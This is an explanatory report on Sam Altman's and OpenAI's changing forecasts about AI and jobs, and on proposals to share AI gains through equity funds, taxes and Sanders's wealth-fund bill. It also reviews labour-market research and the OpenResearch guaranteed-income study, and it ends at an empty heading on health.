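# Sam Altman and OpenAI on job displacement, basic income and political stability

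## What Altman has said about AI and jobs

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015 and is its chief executive. From 2014 to 2019 he was also president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in and advises start-ups. There he launched the research group that became OpenResearch, a non-profit that later ran a large American experiment with cash payments. The experiment was based on the idea of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement and no means test.

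*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) is Altman's fullest case for sharing the gains from AI. As AI does more of the work that people are now paid to do, he argued, the price of many kinds of labour will fall towards zero, and income that used to go to workers will go to the owners of companies and land. If policy does not adapt, he argued, most people will end up worse off and politics will suffer. He wrote that people try to vote money away from each other in a world with little growth, and that a society that denies people a fair chance to advance will not last. He proposed a national fund, the American Equity Fund, that would pay every adult citizen a yearly share in cash and stock.

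All of this depends on a forecast about how AI will affect work, which Altman has made many times to very different audiences. His statements can be quoted selectively to put him on either side of the debate about job displacement.

### The early forecasts

Altman's gloomiest statement may be the oldest. In 2014, he warned of "a new idle class" and explored UBI as an answer to it, according to the economics writer Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*.

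In his March 2021 essay, Altman predicted that within five years, programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten years they would do assembly-line work and maybe become companions, and in the decades after that they would do almost everything, including scientific discovery. The five-year deadline passed in March 2026, and he was right, because chatbots now do both. AI companions also exist already, and the deadline for assembly-line work is 2031. But he did not predict when any lawyers or doctors would lose their jobs. He wrote that "we will discover new jobs", as people always had after a technological revolution.

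In a less quoted passage that matters more for his argument, Altman wrote that people will still have jobs, but many of those jobs will not create much economic value as we think of value today. Because he expected employment to survive while its market value shrank, he could promise new jobs and propose a national dividend in the same essay without contradicting himself.

He said more about those jobs in early 2022, at a seminar held by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he predicted "enormous implications" for the wages of cognitive labour. He expected future work to come from people's desire for human contact and for status, and he thought the desire for status was unlimited. He said some of the new jobs would look "silly and frivolous" to people today but feel important to the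 people doing them. He also said that predictions that a technological revolution would leave no jobs had always been wrong, though he expected AI to change jobs more than any previous revolution had.

Altman also told the seminar to take his technological predictions seriously and to treat his economic and policy ones as "probably bad". William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution who spoke alongside him, thought the danger was the speed of change. Driverless cars would cause severe disruption if they put every Uber and Lyft driver out of work overnight, but drivers could move to other work if the change took many years.

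In February 2023, Altman told Forbes that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) "really truly fully happens", he could imagine many ways it "breaks capitalism". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman did not say when AGI might arrive or how many jobs it might affect. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’*, also quotes him as saying that he loves capitalism and hopes someone finds a better system.

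### Warnings and reassurance, 2025 and 2026

Throughout 2025, Altman usually paired warnings about jobs with reassurance. In January he said on Adam Grant's podcast that the whole economy would eventually transform but that "We always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). On his brother Jack's podcast he said that "a lot of jobs will go away", a remark that Moneywise's *Sam Altman says he was initially wrong about AI* later contrasted with his change of tone. In July he agreed with almost all of the fears about work and human purpose that the comedian Theo Von raised, but still offered a hopeful picture (Fortune, 2025). In August he said that "some classes of jobs will totally go away", but also that a new graduate should feel like the luckiest kid in history. Lichtenberg (2025) reported both remarks in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*. In December he told Jimmy Fallon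 on *The Tonight Show* that jobs might change over "pretty fast", but that he had "no doubt" people would find new ones. Fore (2025), in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*, cited this alongside a warning from Dario Amodei, head of rival Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

Altman was more pessimistic on 11 March 2026, at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock. He said that capitalism had always relied on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that the balance changes if it becomes hard "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that Altman expected a "painful adjustment" over the next few years and did not think anyone knew what to do. Altman also complained that nearly every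 company making layoffs blamed AI, whether or not AI was the cause.

Eleven weeks later, on 26 May, Altman struck a different tone in a video interview for a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference. He said that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, notes that he cited no job numbers and said of the risk that "it still may" come.

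Altman experimented with letting an AI answer his messages under the label "this is Sam's AI", then went back to answering some of them himself because he found that people care about dealing with a person. He concluded that many jobs have a human part that AI will not replace. His own experiment is weak evidence about the whole labour market, but his conclusion fits what he said about human contact in 2022.

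Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted the interview with a speech at the Vatican that same week, in which Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke of "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reported that Altman also wrote on X in 2026 that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people and that "jobs doomerism" was "likely long-term wrong". Smith mentions the cynical reading, that a disliked industry is changing its message, but calls Altman's shift more evolution than revolution, and the dated quotations support that view.

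### The Senra podcast

Altman explained himself at greatest length on 23 August 2026, to the podcaster David Senra. Senra had mentioned a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the head of the shopping-software company Shopify, that 2026 would be the year in which every business was up for grabs. Altman doubted it. He said that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry almost at once. "I was wrong about a few things", he said, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. The mistake he named was about how fast change would come. People, he said, keep doing the same things and buying from the same companies. Sina's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, includes a longer version of this answer, in which he says he is relieved that inertia will make the transition gentler.

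In this admission, Altman withdrew only a timetable for AI to upend businesses, especially software companies. He kept his view of what AI will eventually do. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* points out that he gave no new timetable and did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts had failed.

Altman also gave Senra a different explanation from the one he had offered in May. He said he still pastes text between messaging apps and hunts through his inbox for the easiest email to answer, although Codex, OpenAI's agent for computer work, could do much of this for him. He called this "mostly a product failure". Some work is permanently safe if people want to deal with people, but if habit and clumsy products are holding AI back, that work is safe only until somebody builds a better product, which OpenAI is trying to do. Altman seems to believe both explanations,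 and he has not said how much weight he gives each.

Altman was scathing about the industry's talk of job losses. He mimicked AI developers who announce that half of all jobs will vanish within a year and "we hope you are all okay". This caricatured Amodei's warning, which covered half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs. Altman's larger complaint was that the field had not explained the benefits of AI or how to limit the harm. He thought even those with an answer, such as UBI or the promise that "work will be optional", had said very little about why people should have more power and freedom.

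Altman saw a danger that humans lose control of AI and another that one company, model or person ends up with too much control over it, and he thought the two were slightly in tension. He said some people are so frightened of losing control that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety, and that this reasoning becomes a way to justify seeking power. He presented the resulting offer as a mock letter beginning "Dear peasants", which promises a cure for cancer, material wealth and great entertainment, on condition that "you stop complaining and we'll make all the decisions about the future". He called it a "terrible sales pitch", objecting that people with no say are still subjects even if they are comfortable. Altman named nobody, but Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took Amodei to be the target.

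The objection is serious, and it applies to some of his own statements. The Next Web found a 2025 blog post in which he suggested that enough computing power might let AI cure cancer. In the X post about doomerism, he had promised that people who do not want to work hard will not have to and can still have an "amazing life of prosperity", which is very close to "work will be optional". He had already changed his position on cash payments, at least. In April 2026 he told the chief executive of The Atlantic that he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once did, according to a Business Insider report quoted in AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* summarises an interview in which he preferred "Universal Basic Wealth", an ownership share in what AI produces, because people want agency and a stake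 in the future.

In October Altman repeated his warning more gently, telling Stanford's business school that AI will do "huge numbers of tasks" better, cheaper and faster. He said it will entirely handle "wide swaths" of jobs as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, reports that he advised young people to start something new, because newcomers do relatively well "when the ground is shaking the most". The headline refers to his disappointment with MBA students, who in his view always want to do whatever was cool five years ago. His advice is reasonable for people with drive and savings, but it offers little to someone who wanted an ordinary first job.

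### Tasks, jobs and total employment

Altman's statements about AI and jobs seem much less contradictory if one separates three claims: that AI will automate tasks, that it will eliminate particular jobs, and that it will reduce total employment.

Altman has consistently said that AI will automate tasks on a huge scale. He said in 2025 and again in October 2026 that whole kinds of job will vanish, though in between he revised his view of the pace, especially for entry-level office work. He has denied in nearly every statement since 2021 that total employment will undergo a lasting fall. The one clear exception to this position is his 2014 mention of an "idle class". His May 2026 statement ruling out a jobs apocalypse mostly repeated his earlier view, with more confidence about the near term.

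Altman's case for sharing the gains depends on labour losing value relative to ownership, a claim he was still making in March 2026. It does not depend on any of the three in its strong form.

### What the US labour market shows

Company announcements are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Amazon, HSBC and others have said that AI is replacing some of their jobs, but a firm that overhired has an incentive to blame new technology for its job cuts, as Altman has noted. Payroll records and household surveys are better evidence.

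*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025 by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known evidence of harm. They used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. After adjusting for shocks that affected whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of young software developers fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

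Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, at Harvard, found a similar result in 2025 using résumé and job-posting data covering 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. After early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment did not. The fall came mostly from slower hiring, not layoffs.

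In October 2025 Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported no discernible disruption across the whole workforce in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They used the government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations had shifted. It had shifted only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT existed. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. But workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant. The unemployment finding gives little support to the warnings about job losses from Anthropic's leaders, which have been the loudest.

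These results are compatible. Suppose that workers aged 22 to 25 are about 7% of the employed and that a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations. A 13% shortfall in that group is then about 0.2% of all employment, far too little to see in a national survey. The best evidence for those who think AI is already doing damage is that the losses fall on young workers in exposed occupations and come through reduced hiring, and that the Stanford result holds when technology firms are excluded. The sceptics' best argument is that the decline starts around the end of 2022, when few firms were making serious use of chatbots, but interest rates had risen sharply and the technology industry was reversing its pandemic hiring spree. Controlling for each firm's overall fortunes does not remove the effect of a shock that makes firms cut junior office staff in particular. A weakness of the Harvard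 comparison is that firms that advertise for AI integrators may have been planning to reorganise anyway.

On balance, the evidence supports Altman's move away from predicting a rapid collapse in jobs. It gives him less reason to be delighted about entry-level work, the one area where several studies find a decline.

None of these studies tests the claim that income is moving to owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a rough measure, the share of non-farm business output that goes to workers as pay. In the third quarter of 2025 it was about 54%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share has been falling gradually since around 2000, so AI can explain at most the most recent part of the decline. If Altman's 2021 essay is right, the share will fall much further even while most people stay in work.

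## How the proposed funds would work

If income moves from workers to owners, one remedy is to make everyone an owner. Altman has proposed versions of this since 2017, when he suggested in a blog post, *American Equity*, that every adult US citizen should get a yearly share of GDP. The payments would start at a few hundred dollars each and rise to a combined 10–20% of GDP by the time GDP per head had doubled. GDP per head was then about $60,000, so doubling it to $120,000 would make the eventual payment $12,000 to $24,000 a year if the whole population shared it, and more if only adults did.

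Altman modelled the idea on the joint-stock company, which gets many people to work toward the same goal by giving each of them a stake. But people can't own a share of GDP the way they can own a share of Amazon. The post describes a government benefit whose size follows the economy, and ordinary taxes would have to pay for it. In a footnote on funding, he suggested taxing capital and labour at the same rates and eventually replacing some existing aid programmes.

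### The American Equity Fund

*Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman's March 2021 essay, centres on an American Equity Fund, funded by two annual taxes. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18, to use as they liked.

Altman expected most companies to pay by issuing new shares, which costs them no cash. Private companies have no share price, so he would let those with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue accumulate the tax for a limited time until they went public. Those that stayed private for long could pay in cash. To value land, he suggested using either federal assessors or the valuations that local governments already make for property tax. If too many sale prices in an area differed from the official values,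 the local government would have to reassess the other properties there.

Altman worried that people would keep voting themselves more money, so he wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the range of the tax. He would also ban people from selling, pledging or borrowing against their future payments, since otherwise some would trade a lifetime of income for a lump sum. The ban would not cover shares people had already received, so anyone could sell each year's allotment immediately.

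The tax would start low and reach the full 2.5% only when GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. Altman noted that GDP had taken 13 years to grow by 50% up to 2019, but this is true only before adjusting for inflation. In real terms, the economy grew by about a quarter over those years. If GDP were measured his way, inflation would therefore help bring the full rate into effect sooner.

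### Checking the sum

Altman estimated that the fund would pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. He started from $50 trillion of US company value and $30 trillion of private land and assumed that both would double, to a total of $160 trillion. He then subtracted 15% because the new taxes would lower prices, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. About $8,500 of it would arrive as shares and $5,100 as cash.

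Altman's growth assumptions have held up well so far. Listed US companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025, almost exactly on track for a ten-year doubling from $50 trillion. Land is harder to check because there is no regular official total. House prices are a crude guide, and they rose by about a third between early 2021 and late 2025. If land did the same, it is now worth around $40 trillion. At those values, with the same 15% discount, the full tax would pay about $9,400 per adult today.

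The tax base has two smaller problems. Altman exempted companies below a size he did not state, but counted the value of all companies. He also counted some land twice, since the price of a company's shares already reflects the value of the land it owns.

The 15% discount is the weakest number in the essay. Altman called it "a reasonable assumption" and expected prices to recover within a few years. A standard way to test it is to ask what an investor would pay for an asset that brings in a steady income. Without the tax, the price settles where the income gives investors the yield they want, so an asset that pays $5 a year sells for $100 if they want 5%. With a yearly tax on the asset's value, the income has to cover both the yield and the tax:

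value = payout / (yield + tax rate)

At a 5% yield and a 2.5% tax, the same $5 justifies a price of $5 / 0.075, or about $67, so values fall by a third rather than by Altman's 15%. That reduces the $160 trillion to about $107 trillion and the payment to about $10,700 per adult. At a 3% yield, values fall by 45% and the payment is about $8,700. Values would fall by only 15% if investors demanded a yield of about 14% or doubted that the tax would last.

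A growing economy would eventually bring prices back to their old level, but they would stay a third below where they would have been without the tax, so they would not recover in the sense Altman implied. The plan could still be worthwhile, because even $8,700 a year is a lot of money to most people. But existing owners, including pension savers and ordinary homeowners, would take a much bigger loss at the start than he told them to expect.

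The formula works for companies even though they would pay in shares and keep all their cash, because issuing new shares to others reduces existing owners' percentage of the company. This is called dilution. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that issues 2.5% more shares every year and gives them to the public. The founder's holding falls to 7.8% after ten years and to 5% after 28. A buyer today pays less for each share because it carries a claim on a shrinking percentage of the profits. The founder can still get richer if the company grows faster than the dilution, which is why Altman insisted that the tax be much smaller than companies' average growth rate.

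Landowners would have a different difficulty, because they would owe dollars. A retired woman living alone in a house on land worth $300,000, for example, would owe $7,500 a year and receive $5,100 in cash and $8,500 in shares. She would come out well ahead overall, but she would have to sell some of the shares to pay the bill.

### Gale's objections

William Gale, a tax economist at Brookings, liked the spirit of the plan when he discussed it with Altman at GovAI's 2022 seminar. He agreed that raising income tax would be a poor response to AI, because income tax increasingly falls on labour. But he had doubts about collecting the money. If the government taxed companies and land, he said, people would move their wealth into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If it tried to tax everything, it would have to value every person's unsold assets every year. Governments tend to give up on the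 hard cases, and the tax base erodes.

Altman replied that he had chosen companies and land for this reason. He would have liked a wealth tax on people but thought it too difficult to run, whereas a company is easier to value because it has a share price. He did not much care if rich people bought yachts, because yachts do not compound in value and so cannot produce runaway fortunes.

This answer works well for listed companies but less well for land, which has no daily price, and for private companies, which included OpenAI.

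The philosopher Robert Long asked how Altman would stop companies from moving abroad. In the essay, Altman had proposed a test based on the percentage of revenue a company earns in America, and he told Long that companies already report revenue by region. He hoped the whole world might settle on one rate but admitted that this was "probably a pipe dream". Gale was less worried and thought the international problems were solvable, since the US already taxes foreign companies on their American income. Altman worried more that companies would pay out money to shareholders when they should be investing it, because doing so lowers a company's value and therefore its tax.

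As an alternative, Gale suggested combining a consumption tax with a UBI, which would avoid the need to value wealth. He had found in his research that a value-added tax paired with a UBI could be more progressive than the income tax. But this approach would not give people the stake in companies that Altman cared about most.

### Why shares and not cash

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, asked at the seminar why it mattered whether people got shares or just the money. Altman gave the example of a person who gets $3,000 and resents Jeff Bezos for getting richer when Amazon's share price rises 25% the next year. If that person had instead been given one Amazon share, then worth about $3,000, they would welcome the rise. He compared this with Silicon Valley start-ups, where staff paid in stock care more about the company's long-term success than staff on high salaries do.

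Gale thought the choice would make little difference in the short run. It might matter over ten or twenty years, because he expected people to be more likely to save shares than cash, and a large part of the population owns no shares.

Altman's example works only if the share price rises. Someone who received $8,500 in shares just before a 30% crash would lose $2,550, and might resent Bezos more than before. People who need the money for rent will also sell quickly, mostly to people who are already well off. Poor people would receive new shares every year, but a family that always sells them is in effect receiving a cash benefit. The political effect Altman wanted therefore depends on how many people can afford to keep their shares.

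### OpenAI's 2026 paper

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper it described as "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper lists proposals, most of them outlined in a paragraph or so, and OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises them. Three of the proposals directly concern sharing the gains.

The Public Wealth Fund is the proposed fund closest to Altman's earlier plans. It would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI. The fund could buy long-term assets in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI says governments and AI companies "should work together to determine" where the fund's first money would come from. Gardels, who quotes the passage on the fund at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social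 Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points to Altman's 2.5% tax from 2021 as the source, but OpenAI does not.

Altman's American Equity Fund would put shares in people's own accounts, while under the Public Wealth Fund a national institution would own the assets and citizens would receive the income. Altman's argument about Amazon is weaker for the Public Wealth Fund, because few people feel like owners of something they cannot sell.

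OpenAI also proposed moving taxes from labour to capital. The US government funds Social Security, the state pension, largely through payroll taxes, and OpenAI warned that this money could dry up if income shifts from wages to profits. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* quotes the same warning about health coverage for the poor and food aid. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's remedies, which include higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor". OpenAI gave no tax rates.

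Gale had already criticised the last of these at the 2022 seminar, calling Bill Gates's proposed robot tax "a really bad idea". He said that if a robot is any technology that saves labour, then washing machines and Microsoft Windows are robots. Taxing such things would also work against the many policies that subsidise investment. A tax on automated labour would face the same problem of definition, probably to a greater degree, since AI agents are harder to count than machines.

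The remaining proposal is a safety net that expands automatically. When measures of AI-driven job loss pass a preset level, unemployment benefits and wage insurance (which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job) would rise without a new vote in Congress. The increases would phase out once conditions settled, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The attraction is speed, because a sudden wave of layoffs could happen faster than legislatures can respond.

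How well a trigger works depends on what the government measures. A trigger tied to the national unemployment rate would have missed the recent job losses among young workers. One tied to particular occupations would be more sensitive, but would also go off for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rise in interest rates.

OpenAI is paying other organisations to work on some of these gaps. In August it announced grants to 14 projects, worth $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the Tax Foundation will compare ways to tax an economy that uses more AI, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design insurance that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The results are due in 2027.

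### The offer of 5%

OpenAI has been more specific in private. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had suggested giving the US government 5% of its equity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) says the talks were at an early stage, though OpenAI had first raised the idea more than a year earlier. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* says other leading American AI developers would each put 5% into the same investment vehicle.

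The July reports describe no signed agreement and no commitment from any other company. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a month earlier, a person close to Anthropic had said the company was not discussing a stake with the administration. Nolan also quotes industry estimates that put a stake at 1% to 5%. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told her that the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares. He said nobody had settled who would run the fund, whether it would vote its shares or how the money would reach households.

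Torres (2026), in *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake*, values the stake at $15 billion, but this rests on a 2025 valuation of $300 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports the valuation from the funding round that OpenAI completed in the spring. At $852 billion, 5% is worth $42.6 billion, or about $170 for each of 250 million adults. In October, OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*. That would raise the stake's value to $70 billion, or $280 per adult.

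These are one-off sums. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value a year, each adult would get $8.50 a year at the lower valuation and $14 at the higher one. The fund would have to sell shares to pay even that, because OpenAI loses money and has no profits to distribute. The gift is also small compared with Altman's 2021 plan. Under the full tax in that plan, OpenAI would owe about $21 billion in shares every year, so two years of the tax would equal the gift.

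### Sanders's compulsory half

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, took OpenAI's proposal as support for a far bigger one. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the equity of the largest AI companies. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies would have 90 days to pay in shares. Those with other lines of business would have to split them off, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

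The shares would go to a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run it and use its votes to block decisions they considered harmful. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal government representation on each company's board.

Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and that a 5% yearly dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct: $350 billion shared among about 340 million people is roughly $1,030 each. But $7 trillion is half of $14 trillion, a total that must include the AI businesses of chipmakers and cloud-computing firms as well as start-ups like OpenAI. Payments of that size would also leave none of the dividend for the health care, education and housing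 that Sanders wants it to support.

Fortune (2026) asks how the government would earn income from such investments. Fast-growing technology companies pay small dividends or none. If the fund had to sell shares to make every payment, its 50% stake would shrink to about 25% in 14 years. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. The government would have put in no cash, but a fund that owns half the shares would bear half of any fall in their value, and the dividend it pays would fall too.

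Sanders justifies taking half by arguing that AI companies built their models from humanity's accumulated writing and knowledge, a public resource like Alaska's oil. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Alaska and Norway filled their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (reported by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders's argument has some force for companies that train models on other people's work, but much less for firms that build data centres or robots.

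Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

| | American Equity Fund (2021) | OpenAI's offer (2026) | Sanders's bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Large companies in every industry, and landowners | OpenAI, and other AI developers if they agree | Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales |
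| Compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How much | 2.5% of value every year | Up to 5% of equity, once | 50% of equity, once |
| Who holds the shares | Individual citizens | An investment vehicle, control undecided | A federal fund with votes and board seats |
| Worth to the public | $13,600 per adult a year on Altman's assumptions; $10,700 at a 5% yield | About $170 per adult in total | About $1,000 per person a year |

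Altman's 2021 plan is closer to Sanders's bill than its rate of 2.5% a year makes it look. After 28 years, half the shares in every large American company would be ones the company had given to the public. Sanders wants to reach half in 90 days, in one industry, and to use the voting rights that come with the shares. Altman would have divided the shares among 250 million people, who could sell them and would rarely be able to act together.

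The plans also differ in how much lost income they could replace. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, which argues that a fund of this kind could not keep up if AI displaced even a small part of that. Altman's $3.4 trillion a year would cover more than a quarter of those total earnings, Sanders's dividend about 3%, and a 5% payout on the OpenAI gift less than 0.02%.

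## What the OpenResearch cash study found

Altman has also helped pay for research on cash payments. In January 2016 he announced on Y Combinator's blog that the firm wanted to fund a study of basic income. He was fairly confident that some version of it would become national policy as technology eliminated traditional jobs, and he wanted to know beforehand how it would affect people. He asked whether they would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received.

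Y Combinator hired Elizabeth Rhodes, a social scientist, to study basic income. Her group, later renamed OpenResearch, ran a small pilot in Oakland, California, and then spent several years preparing a much larger experiment. Altman helped raise about $60 million for it, including $14 million of his own, according to press reports from 2024. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health also gave grants.

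Altman did not run the experiment or write up the results. Two other non-profits distributed the money, a survey centre at the University of Michigan interviewed the participants, and four of the six main authors work at universities. The team registered its planned analyses in advance, which limited its freedom to pick favourable results afterwards. Rhodes and one other author work for OpenResearch, but an organisation set on promoting basic income would be unlikely to have invented these findings.

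### How the experiment worked

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,000 people aged 21 to 40, recruited from 19 counties in and around Dallas and Chicago. No participant's household earned more than three times the federal poverty line, and the average household income was about $29,900. About 58% of participants had a job and 57% lived with children. The non-profits left out people in subsidised housing or on disability benefits, because the extra income might have caused them to lose that help.

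Most participants joined after getting a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. Everyone received $50 at first. A random draw then gave each person a one-in-three chance of $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The 2,000 people in the control group stayed on $50, which gave them a reason to keep answering surveys. The larger payment was $12,000 a year, close to the $13,500 that Altman expected his American Equity Fund to pay each adult.

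The larger payment was assigned at random, so the two groups started out almost identical. Their average household incomes, for example, differed by less than $60. The pandemic, inflation and other events of the next three years affected both groups, so any gap that opened between them and was too big to be luck was caused by the larger payment. The comparison matters because incomes were rising fast even in the control group, where the average household went from about $30,000 a year to $48,000. Someone who had followed only the recipients of the larger payment would have seen their earnings rise too, and might have concluded that the money made them work more.

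### Work and earnings

The cash made recipients work somewhat less. These are the main estimates from the January 2026 revision of the paper. The last column shows roughly the range of effects that fit the data, about two standard errors either side of each estimate.

| | Control group | Effect of the cash | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
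| Own wages per year | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Household income per year, without the cash | $48,200 | −$4,300 | −$6,300 to −$2,300 |

The researchers' preferred estimate is that recipients' own income fell by $1,800 a year, or about 5%. This combines small falls in self-employment and other income with a fall in wages that is not quite statistically significant by itself. They are more certain that household income fell, but they think the survey answers exaggerate the amount and prefer an estimate of $3,200. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. On these figures, a household earned 28 cents less for every extra dollar it was given, so the answer to Altman's question about economic value is no, at least within three years.

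When the results first made news in July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues reported a $1,500 fall in income and a fall of only 2 points in employment, with much the same change in hours. An intermediate version put the fall in income at about $2,000. The estimated fall in employment has doubled since July 2024, to 4.1 points. Most of the increase seems to come from records that employers file with state unemployment-insurance agencies. Survey answers alone still give a fall of 2.3 points and the records alone give 6.6, while the 4.1 estimate combines both. The records miss some contract and gig work, so 6.6 may be too high, but the team found no sign that recipients were moving into that kind of work.

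The gap between the groups widened during the experiment, then seemed to narrow near the end as recipients looked harder for work. In employer records from after the payments stopped, the gap is smaller and no longer statistically significant. This offers some reassurance that three years of payments do not ruin recipients' careers.

Recipients held out slightly longer for work, but the jobs they found were no better, contrary to one hope for basic income. Their average spell without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. The team compared 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, stability and treatment at work, and found no improvement. Hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents.

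Recipients did not get significantly more education either, though those in their twenties may have studied slightly more. They became more interested in starting a business but were not measurably more likely to start one. The businesses they did start were small, such as a vending machine one participant bought for an apartment block. Phone diaries show that recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, not on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

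### Spending and savings

Recipients' recorded spending rose by $284 a month, which accounts for 30 cents of each extra dollar they received. Lower household earnings account for another 28 cents, and savings for roughly none. The remaining 44 cents are unaccounted for. Vivalt and colleagues think most of this is spending that people failed to report, a common problem in such surveys.

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik et al., 2025) found that spending rose most on housing, food and cars. Recipients accumulated slightly more financial assets but also more debt, so their net worth was about what it would have been without the cash. Their credit scores improved, but they were no less likely to fall behind on payments or go bankrupt.

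In standard economic models, a person who knew the payments would stop after three years would save about 90% of the money. Recipients saved less than that, which adds to the doubt that poorer people would keep the shares they received under Altman's plan, although they may treat yearly shares differently from monthly cash.

Parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. They also reported that their children had more developmental difficulties and stress. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause et al., 2025) suggests that parents who watch more closely may notice more problems. Most outcomes in school records hardly changed.

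### Health and well-being

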